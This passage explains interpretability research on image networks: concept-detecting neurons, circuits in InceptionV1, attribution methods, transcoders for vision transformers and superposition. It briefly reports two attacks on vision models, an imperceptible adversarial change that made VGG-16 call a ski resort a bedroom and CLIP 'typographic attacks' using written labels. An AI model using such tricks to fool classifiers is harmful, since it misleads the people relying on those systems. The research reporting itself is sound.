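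The rotated layer had 80% fewer different detectors than the original, whereas it should have had about as many if labels fitted any direction equally well. Individual neurons in this network were therefore much easier to match with concepts than random combinations were. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found something similar in InceptionV1, where random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. Neither result rules out that some carefully chosen combinations are better still. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows for this by defining a "unit" as any single number computed from the input, including a weighted combination of neurons.

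The number of concept detectors also depends on the network and its training. Zhou and colleagues counted more distinct detectors in the last convolutional layers of ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks than in InceptionV1, which outscored only AlexNet. So not every measure supports InceptionV1's reputation for unusually meaningful neurons. Training on scenes produced more object detectors than training on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene such as a kitchen requires recognising many objects in it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its inputs contained no colour.

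Neurons can also change what they detect. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls. About 54% of the units in the last convolutional layer kept their labels. When a unit's label changed, the old and new concepts often had similar shapes, textures or colours.

### From edges to objects in InceptionV1

Google Research's announcement of the visualizations, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), described InceptionV1 as detecting edges, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. The next table gives examples for successive layers. Those for the first five layers come from a study by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, and the rest come from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

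| Layer | Examples of what its neurons detect |
|---|---|
| First convolution | Edges at particular angles, contrasts between colours |
| 1 × 1 convolution | Edges with less dependence on exact position or which side is bright |
| Second large convolution | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | Boundaries of objects, spirals, fur, rough shapes of small heads |
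| mixed4a | Bookshelves, dogs' eyes, text |
| mixed4b | Architecture, trees, billiard balls |
| mixed4c | Wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leads |
| mixed4d | Dogs' snouts, snakes' heads, primates |
| mixed4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| mixed5a | Candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | Mostly collages without a clear subject |

The first five layers have 1,056 channels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted them into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, and found similar families in other networks. In the first layer, edge detectors almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, like h₁ and h₂ in the two-pixel network. But the researchers warn that they created these categories by hand, that some are only for convenience, and that they spent just a few minutes on many of the neurons.

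The progression is broadly clear, but the layers overlap considerably. Some neurons in mixed3b already detect boundaries between objects, while others still compare the colour at the centre of a small area with the colour around it. In mixed4e, many neurons distinguish particular animal species, but others still detect complex textures such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. Neurons that react to several concepts become common from mixed4d on. In mixed4e, the concepts a single neuron reacts to usually look alike, such as sombreros and satellite dishes.

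In InceptionV1's last module, mixed5b, the neurons no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. In AlexNet, by contrast, people agreed most about the last convolutional layer, conv5. The two layers may not be comparable, because AlexNet has several fully connected layers after conv5, whereas InceptionV1 computes its class scores directly from the averages of mixed5b. The methods also differ, and a unit whose visualization looks like nonsense may still have a recognisable pattern in the photographs that activate it most.

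A later application of Network Dissection found the same gradual progression in VGG-16 trained on scenes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, counted the different concepts that its units matched:

| Layer of VGG-16 | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 (last convolution) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

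The number of parts detected was highest in conv5_1, two layers before the number of objects peaked. These figures are not directly comparable with the AlexNet counts, which included several units for the same concept. The 2020 study also set the activation threshold at 1% and took its labels from another neural network instead of people.

The progression from edges to objects occurs across the layers of a trained network, and detectors do not go through the same sequence during training. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that AlexNet's conv5 units detected textures or materials before they became detectors of objects or parts.

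### Shape or texture

The sequence from edges to objects suggests that the network recognises a cat by assembling its shape from smaller shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested this with images whose shape and texture point to different classes. They used style transfer, a technique that gives one image the visual texture of another, to produce a cat with elephant skin. A network should classify this image as a cat if it relies on shape and as an elephant if it relies on texture.

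Given an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri, a kind of lemur, and 9.6% to black swan. That left about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat. For a close-up of elephant skin with no animal shape, it assigned 81.4% to Indian elephant. Across many images with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and Michaelis found that networks trained on ImageNet strongly favoured texture, unlike people.

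The network's design did not make this reliance on texture inevitable. Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same type of network on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the original textures. Texture no longer helped identify the class, so the network learned to rely on shape.

The experiment measures the final classification, so it does not show that shape detectors are missing. InceptionV1 has neurons for curves and boundaries. A network can detect a cat's outline in its hidden layers and still give more weight to the skin when it chooses a class. But the result is a good reason to distrust labels such as "dog detector" or "cat detector", since a neuron with such a label might respond to a patch of fur alone.

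Network Dissection can't easily settle this either. In a normal photograph, a dog's fur and the dog itself cover nearly the same pixels, so a fur detector and a dog detector could have almost the same overlap score. Telling them apart requires images that show fur without a dog, or a dog's shape without fur. The spoon that activated unit 143 happened to be such a test, while Geirhos and Michaelis made their images for this purpose.

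### Removing the detectors

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested whether VGG-16 uses what its neurons detect. They set selected units in its last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could distinguish photographs of each scene class from photographs of other scenes, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

The four units with the largest individual effects on the "ski resort" class detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers chose these units using training images and tested the removal of larger groups of units on other photographs.

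| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units only reduced accuracy over all 365 classes from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was specific to ski resorts. Results were similar for other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

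This is much stronger evidence than a matching label because it shows that the decision depends on these units. It doesn't prove that the labels describe everything the units contribute. If the snow unit also responded to white buildings, removing it would eliminate both signals. Bau and colleagues did find that units important to many classes tended to match concepts better than units important to one class or none.

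They also examined an adversarial attack that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, although the altered photograph looked unchanged to a person. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and the units for beds, heads and sofas responded where there were no such objects. So units that are useful detectors on ordinary photographs can still be easy to fool.

A unit with a low overlap score can still be a good detector. Unit 150 in the same layer scored only 9.0% for airplanes, partly because the score depends on how closely the unit's active region fits their outlines. But when Bau and colleagues used the unit's strongest activation to distinguish airplanes from other ImageNet objects, its balanced accuracy, which gives airplanes and other objects equal weight, was 85.6%. The network had learned this without any labels for airplanes, only for places where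 they may be found, such as airfields and hangars.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In networks trained with captions, some neurons respond to a subject in forms that look very different. Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match images with text, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) describes the neurons that Goh's team found in CLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50, as selective for images and text with similar meanings.

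The best-known example is a neuron that responds to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, and also to an image of the word "spider". The encoder receives only pixels, so it has to recognise the written word by its appearance, as it does the costume. Similar captions accompany the two, and CLIP's training rewards the encoder for representing images with similar captions alike. Shared edges or textures do not explain why both excite the same neuron. Goh, Olah and colleagues also found neurons for public figures, emotions and regions of the world, and compared these neurons to ones in the human brain that respond to a particular person in different kinds of images.

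The team discovered the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the images in a dataset that activated it most. For some neurons, including ones for regions, mental health and Donald Trump, they also labelled more than 1,500 images in total to see how the content varied with the strength of activation. Some neurons behaved differently at medium and strong activations, so their top images alone would have given an incomplete description.

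CLIP's ability to read also made it vulnerable to misleading text. Goh, Olah and colleagues showed that writing the name of something else on an object could change its classification to the written name. These "typographic attacks" worked both when CLIP compared an image with written class names and when the researchers classified the encoder's activations with a linear probe.

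## How the weights between layers build complex detectors from simple ones

When one layer detects wheels and car windows and a later layer detects cars, the weights between layers determine how the network gets from the first to the second. Knowing what each layer detects does not explain this step. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying these weights directly. They called a set of closely connected features, together with the weights between them, a circuit.

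First-layer weights apply to pixels, but a weight in a later layer connects two neurons, so it means little unless we know what both neurons detect. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares labelled neurons to a program's variables, such as "is_wheel" and "is_car", and the weights to the code that calculates them, which a list of the variables leaves out.

### Reading a convolutional weight

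A convolutional weight connects an earlier channel, at one position in the area the convolution covers, to a later channel. When the earlier feature appears at that position, a positive weight raises the later neuron's activation and a negative weight lowers it. All the weights from one earlier channel to one later channel form a small grid, which researchers can display as a picture.

Here is a made-up car detector. It covers three positions, one above another, and receives input from two channels, one for car windows and one for wheels. Its bias is −2.

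| Position | Weight on windows | Weight on wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the window channel has an activation of 3 wherever it detects windows, and the wheel channel has an activation of 2 wherever it detects wheels.

| Photograph | Sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Car (windows at the top, wheels at the bottom) | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
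| Upside-down car | −3 − 2 − 2 = −7 | 0 |
| Bicycle (wheels at the bottom) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| House (windows at the top) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

The neuron responds strongly only when both parts are in the right places. Researchers can see this from the weights without running any photographs through the network.

InceptionV1 has a neuron much like this in mixed4c. Olah and colleagues found that features from the previous layer excite it when there are windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. (The next layer has no equally clean car detector. It spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.)

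The real weights need some preparation before anyone can read them this way. Because a 1 × 1 convolution usually precedes InceptionV1's 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions, no single stored number connects "wheel" to "car". Researchers multiply the two sets of weights together:

W(c → k, p) = Σ_b U(c → b) · V(b → k, p),

where c is the earlier channel, k the later one, p the position and b each of the channels in between. This leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. The product is accurate when the intermediate channels are active and misleading when the ReLU has switched some of them off.

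### Dog heads facing left and right

Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit for dog heads through four layers. In three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the difference between them. At the end, some neurons receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

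The simplest version of this design is the two-pixel network from earlier. If a is the evidence for a head facing left and b the evidence for one facing right, the two pathways are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and the final neuron adds them. It responds to either direction, but not to equal evidence for both. Olah and colleagues also noticed that the design resembles exclusive-or, although the real pathways contain more neurons and need not cancel completely.

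The positions of the weights make sense too. Neurons that detect a head joined to a neck receive positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre towards opposite sides, so their snouts can line up at the same point.

The weights in the main pathways rule out a cruder explanation, that the final neurons add up eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement. Such neurons would also respond to heads facing both ways, and the photographs that activate them most strongly might look much the same. The cruder explanation could still be partly true, because neurons that detect parts of heads also connect more directly to the final neurons, bypassing both pathways.

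If the circuit works as described, damaging one pathway should affect how the network classifies animals facing one way. Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is weaker evidence than Bau and colleagues' measurements after removing units from a scene classifier, because Olah's slides give no error rates, but it tests a more specific prediction.

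### The curve detectors

Researchers have studied a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b more closely than any other circuit in InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own preferred orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and smaller curve detectors in mixed3a.

A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each smaller curve detector to each larger one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or close to zero. Each short section of a large curve looks like a small curve at a similar angle, and the larger detector adds up the evidence for these sections. When the smaller detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. This probably helps to explain why the detectors in mixed3b don't respond to curves turned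 by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3a respond weakly.

The grids rotate with the detector's preferred orientation, so a person who understands one of the ten largely understands the others. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether these neurons really detect curves. Feature visualization always produced curves, even when the researchers optimized the images to differ from one another. They then looked at one neuron, number 379, across the ImageNet photographs and found that it was active in 11% of cases. It responded most strongly to curves like the one in its visualization, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Straight lines left it near its activation threshold, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited it most.

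Many of the photographs that excited the neuron most showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks. The researchers tested this with drawings of plain curves, which contain nothing else. Some of them raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The response depended on orientation and curvature, but little on colour or lighting. Sharp angles excited the neuron less than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

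To test the whole family, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of the detectors. As that neuron's response faded, its neighbour's grew. Together the neurons cover most orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations fill part of these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve features that fill other gaps and are not apparent from single neurons.

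Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. Nearly all the images that excited it strongly showed curves. However, strong responses are rare, and he saw no curve in many of the images that produced weaker ones. After weighting the responses by size and frequency, the team calculated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average activation.

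Cammarata and colleagues think that labelling errors explain much of the remainder. When they displayed which features in mixed3a had contributed to a response, they often saw faint curves that the labellers had missed. They may well be right, but those pictures come from the same network that the labels were used to test, so they can't independently confirm the result. There is very good evidence that curves cause strong responses, but weaker evidence that the neuron does nothing else.

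The weights provide three more arguments that these neurons detect curves. First, the researchers could read a plausible method for detecting curves from the weights. Second, the later neurons that receive strong input from the curve detectors detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals. Third, the team rebuilt the detectors from scratch. According to Olah, they wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rebuilt detectors responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less tolerant of different colours and textures.

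This rebuilding test is hard to pass by accident, since a network built from a mistaken theory would probably not work. But a working copy shows only that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, and other methods might produce the same outputs, as the two solutions to the two-pixel task did. Evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same method has to come from its own weights, and Olah and colleagues don't know what many of the smaller ones do. A single curve detector has 6,400 combined weights, one for each of mixed3a's 256 channels at each of 25 positions, and a thousand weights of 0.01 can together matter as much as ten weights of 1.

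### Attribution between hidden layers

Weights describe connections that are the same for every photograph. To find out which of them mattered in a particular photograph, researchers use attribution between hidden layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates the contribution of an earlier neuron by multiplying its activation a by the rate at which a later quantity y changes with it:

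attribution = a × ∂y/∂a.

If y is the later neuron's sum before its ReLU, the rate of change is the weight. For the car in the example above, the windows contribute 3 × 1 = 3 and the wheels 2 × 1 = 2. Adding the bias of −2 gives the correct sum of 3. For the photograph of a house, the wheels contribute nothing, although the weight on them has not changed.

This calculation is exact, and the order in which the parts are considered doesn't matter. That changes when y comes after a ReLU. Suppose y is the car neuron's final activation, ReLU(windows + wheels − 2), and the starting image has neither part. The activation then rises from 0 to 3, and the credit can be divided in several ways.

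| Method | Windows | Wheels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Add the windows first, then the wheels | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Add the wheels first, then the windows | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Add both gradually together | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

Activation × gradient gives a total of 5 because it applies the neuron's current rate of response to all the evidence, even though the first 2 units only brought the neuron to its threshold. The other methods give the correct total but assign the wheels anywhere from none to two-thirds of the credit.

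A single threshold can cause this disagreement, and an attribution from a class score to the pixels must pass through every threshold in the network. Attribution between neighbouring layers avoids most of the problem because the mapping between them is close to linear.

Even a single step in InceptionV1 isn't always linear. The combined weights ignore a ReLU, and some modules have max pooling between them. For maps of position, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes sharing the gradient among the pooled neurons in proportion to their activations, because the true gradient produced noise and checkerboard patterns. This makes the maps clearer, but they no longer show exactly what the network computed.

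Correlated features also complicate attribution. If windows and wheels nearly always appear together in photographs of cars, training could put most of the weight on either one with similar results. Attribution correctly measures how much this network relies on each, but it doesn't show that the network needed both to recognise cars.

Researchers can link several short steps into a longer explanation. The interface in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lets a user select a channel and see which channels in lower layers contributed most to it and which in higher layers it supported. Each step leaves out many small contributions, though, so a long chain may omit much of what produced the class score.

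### Three claims about features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* makes three general claims about neural networks. The first is that features are their basic units, and that people can study and understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction, which may be one neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues presented all three as speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which were broadly right and one badly wrong.

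The curve detectors are the best support for the first claim. Beyond them, Olah and colleagues rely largely on their own experience. Thousands of hours of examining neurons convinced them that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as the one for cats and cars described earlier, are an obvious exception. Allowing combinations of neurons to count as features deals with this exception, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, because whenever a neuron makes no sense, someone can suggest that the real feature lies in another direction.

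The second claim is easier to test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do, and the dog-head circuit and the rebuilt curve detectors both meet this standard to some extent. But these tests cover only small parts of the network, so they support the view that some circuits are understandable, but not a claim about neural networks in general.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet. The same networks had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet objects.

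To show that circuits are universal, researchers would have to find both similar neurons and the same pattern of weights, over several layers, in each network. Similar neurons are not enough because two neurons can respond to many of the same photographs and still detect different things, like the fur and dog detectors discussed earlier.

Biology provides some additional support. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet with 362 shapes originally used on neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, and found units with similar shape preferences. Curve detectors in several networks also respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, a quirk nobody would have designed. *Curve Detectors* mentions weak evidence for the same preference in a macaque V4 neuron. A shared quirk like this is stronger evidence than the curve detectors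 themselves, because almost any system that recognises objects has a use for curves.

Universality also seems to have limits. Olah remarked in his talk that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack the kind of meaningful features found in ImageNet classifiers. There is reasonably good evidence that a few simple features are universal across networks trained on photographs, but little evidence that high-level features or complete circuits are.

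### Were the circuits chosen because they were tidy?

The examples of cars detected from windows above wheels, and curves from smaller curves, were to some extent chosen because they are clear. Anyone who searches thousands of neurons for something understandable will probably find it, even in a network that is mostly incomprehensible. The researchers had also chosen InceptionV1 partly because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful.

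The research also turned up features that nobody had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes one example, a group of fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a that the researchers found while going through the early layers systematically. This counts against the suspicion that people can recognise only the features they already had in mind, but it doesn't show how many other neurons remain unexplained.

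Olah said in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 channels, then about 845 of the 3,000 are in those layers, and the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. The slides don't define what it takes to understand a neuron, and other researchers might have counted fewer.

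Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months on ten neurons, compared with a few minutes for many of the other early neurons. The curve circuit therefore isn't representative of how well the team understood the other 3,000.

The objection that researchers selected their examples matters more for some conclusions than for others. If removing a detector has the predicted effect, the circuit is real, however the researchers came to choose it. But selected examples can't show that most of a network consists of such circuits. That would require drawing neurons at random, explaining each one, and testing the explanations against edits to the weights. Olah did not claim to have done this, and in the same talk he said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

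### Automated searches

Examining circuits by hand also takes too long for larger networks. Mixed3a and mixed3b alone have 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of channels between them. In automated circuit discovery, a program removes or alters connections, measures the effect on a chosen output, and keeps the connections that matter.

The two-pixel network shows how such a search can go wrong. Suppose the program tests it only on all black, all white and the edge that is bright on the left. The second hidden neuron, ReLU(b − a), is zero for all three images, so the program can delete it without changing any of these outputs. The remaining circuit then misses every edge that is bright on the right. A search can therefore find only the connections that matter for the images it uses. It can also overlook duplicates if it deletes one connection at a time, much as covering one of two dogs may leave the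 class probability unchanged. Even when the search succeeds, someone still has to work out what the remaining neurons detect.

As transformers spread, much of the research on circuits moved from image classifiers to language models, where researchers have combined automated searches with sparse features. Each feature is a learned combination of neurons, and only a few features are active at a time. These features help with neurons that have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

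### Cross-layer transcoders in vision transformers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, brought one of these methods from language models to vision. A transcoder is a separately trained stand-in for the MLP in a transformer layer. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it does so through a large set of features that are mostly inactive. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features found in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers:

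zᵢ = φ(xᵢEᵢ), ŷⱼ = Σ_{i≤j} zᵢW_{i→j}.

Here xᵢ is the vector that enters the MLP in layer i. The matrix Eᵢ converts it into feature values, and φ sets most of them to zero. The estimated output of the MLP in layer j, ŷⱼ, is a weighted sum of the remaining features from that layer and all earlier layers. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real output.

The researchers used two 12-layer versions of CLIP's vision transformer, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide images into patches of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels respectively. For each vector of 768 numbers, the transcoder has 16 × 768 = 12,288 features per layer. In two of the three variants they tested, at most 128 of these are active at once. The last layer can draw on features from all 12 layers, so up to 1,536 features may contribute to its output for a single patch. This is half the number of units in the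 original MLP, which is sparse for a transcoder but still a lot for a person to examine.

The transcoders reproduced an average of 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs across layers, depending on the network, the dataset and the transcoder variant. They were least accurate in the middle layers. In ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, one of the better variants reproduced about 86% of the variance around layers 7 to 9.

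Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced the network's MLPs with the transcoders and measured how accurately CLIP matched images to written class names. The next table shows the results for ViT-B/32 with one of the variants. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, COCO contains everyday scenes, and ImageNet-100 has 100 of the ImageNet classes.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
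|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 61.7 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| All 12 layers, summary token only | 61.7 | 43.4 | 80.9 |
| Last 5 layers, all tokens | 62.1 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 51.1 | 39.1 | 68.9 |

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders for the summary token alone did not reduce accuracy, but this is a fairly easy test, because the original MLPs still processed all 49 patches that ViT-B/32 makes from a 224 × 224 pixel image. When transcoders replaced the MLPs for the patches too, errors from the early layers passed into the later ones and accumulated, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 11.5 percentage points.

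The size of this loss depends heavily on the variant used. In ViT-B/16, one variant replaced every MLP for every token and still reached 83.1% on ImageNet-100, compared with 84.3% for the original network. Another variant fell to 70.8%. Allowing features to act across layers did not generally make the replacement more accurate. With full replacement in ViT-B/32, ordinary transcoders, which work within one layer, reached 70.1% on ImageNet-100, compared with 68.9% for the cross-layer version.

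The cross-layer version has the advantage of dividing each MLP output into contributions from different layers. Most of the final MLP output for the patches came from features in that same layer, while the contributions for the summary token were spread widely over the earlier layers.

To check these scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the last MLP output in ViT-B/32. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers left it at 80.6%. The results on the other datasets were less convincing. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the top four layers lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 60.0%, almost as much as removing the top one (59.7%), and on COCO neither change made much difference.

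These experiments show what the transcoder's estimate depends on, which may differ from what the original network depends on. Training rewards the transcoder for producing the right output, however it computes it. If a feature in layer 2 happens to predict what the MLP in layer 10 will compute, the transcoder can use that shortcut and attribute the output to layer 2, even though the original network computes it in layer 10.

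The scores also apply to whole layers rather than individual features, so they don't yet provide a circuit like the car detector's, with named parts and their positions. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave tracing concepts from early to late layers for future work, along with the attention heads, which the transcoders do not replace. Omitting attention is a serious limitation for a circuit like the car detector, because when a car's windows and wheels fall in different patches, a vision transformer can combine them only through attention.

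## Why one neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated things

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* contrasts 4e:55 with a monosemantic neuron, whose strong responses depend on a single feature.

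Such neurons undermine any explanation that takes a layer one neuron at a time. Suppose 4e:55 has an activation of 3 and a later neuron has a weight of 1 on it. Its contribution is 3 whether a cat or a car caused the activation. A researcher can look at the photograph to find out which it was, but then the explanation relies on the researcher's own ability to recognise a cat. If removing the neuron made the network worse at recognising both cats and cars, this would show that the network uses the neuron for both, but not how later layers tell them apart. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock to reverse-engineering InceptionV1 through its neurons.

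### Superposition

The leading explanation for these neurons has been superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If every neuron represented one feature, a layer with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features, but photographs contain far more things worth detecting. According to the hypothesis, the network fits in extra features by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

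The smallest useful example has three features and a layer of only two numbers. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. (Neural collapse produces the same angle between the averages of three classes.)

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Trumpet | 0 | −1 |

The layer adds up the directions of the features in the photograph, h = Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The next layer reads out feature i by using its direction as weights, rᵢ = vᵢ · h. The three directions have length 1 and are 120° apart, so each has an inner product of 1 with itself and cos 120° = −0.5 with the other two. A feature that is present therefore adds 1 to its own readout and subtracts 0.5 from each of the others.

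| In the photograph | Cat readout | Car readout | Trumpet readout | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and trumpet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the cat is present, the ReLU removes the two negative values and leaves the correct result. When the cat and the car are both present, each readout has only half its proper strength. When all three objects are present, their directions cancel, and the next layer receives the same values as if none of them were there.

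The layer's second number is 0.5 for a cat face and 0.5 for a car front. Anyone who studied it alone would find the same odd mixture as in 4e:55, although cats and cars have nothing in common here except their place in the arrangement. (The example is simplified, since its two numbers can be negative and InceptionV1's activations can't.)

More features can share the two numbers, but the errors get worse. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a plain-language account of the hypothesis, describes two neurons that represent five concepts. If the five directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31, so a single feature produces a false readout of 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias could remove this error, but it would also weaken the correct readout. If two features on either side of a third are both present, the absent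 one gets a readout of 0.62 and the two real ones get 0.19 each. In the post's example of this kind of confusion, a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at the same time might read them as "apple".

### Why rare features favour superposition

Whether these errors are acceptable depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features appears in a proportion p of photographs, independently of the others. Without superposition, the layer could use one number for each of two features and ignore the third. This causes a squared error of 1 whenever the third feature is present, which averages to p across all photographs.

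With superposition, there is no error when one feature is present. With two, two readouts are each wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.5. With three, it is 3. The average is

0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

| How often each feature appears | Error if the layer ignores one feature | Error with superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

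Superposition is better whenever p is below about 46%. At 1%, its error is about 66 times smaller, because two rare features almost never appear together. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes accounts for about a thousandth of the training photographs, so letting features overlap should reduce the error of a network trained on them.

This makes superposition plausible in InceptionV1, but doesn't show that the network uses it. The main evidence from the network itself was the car circuit in *Zoom In*, where the car signal from mixed4c spreads over several dog neurons in the next layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took this to be superposition. If they were right, researchers have to separate the overlapping features before they can interpret the layer, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

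### Polysemanticity without superposition

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Superposition is one possible cause, and it concerns how many features a whole layer encodes.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons encode two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both features, so it is polysemantic. But there are no more features than neurons, and because the directions are perpendicular, each feature can be read out without disturbing the other. The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet's activations produced mixtures like this without adding any features.

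A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. One commenter on the post imagined an observer who doesn't know what entropy is studying something that tracks it. Its output would rise with temperature and also when two separate gases mixed, so the observer might conclude that it was polysemantic.

### The V-shape explanation of 4e:55

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers made this kind of mistake with 4e:55. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks. When he looked again at the images that excite the neuron, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box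 Assumptions*, he said he had noticed this within about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network.

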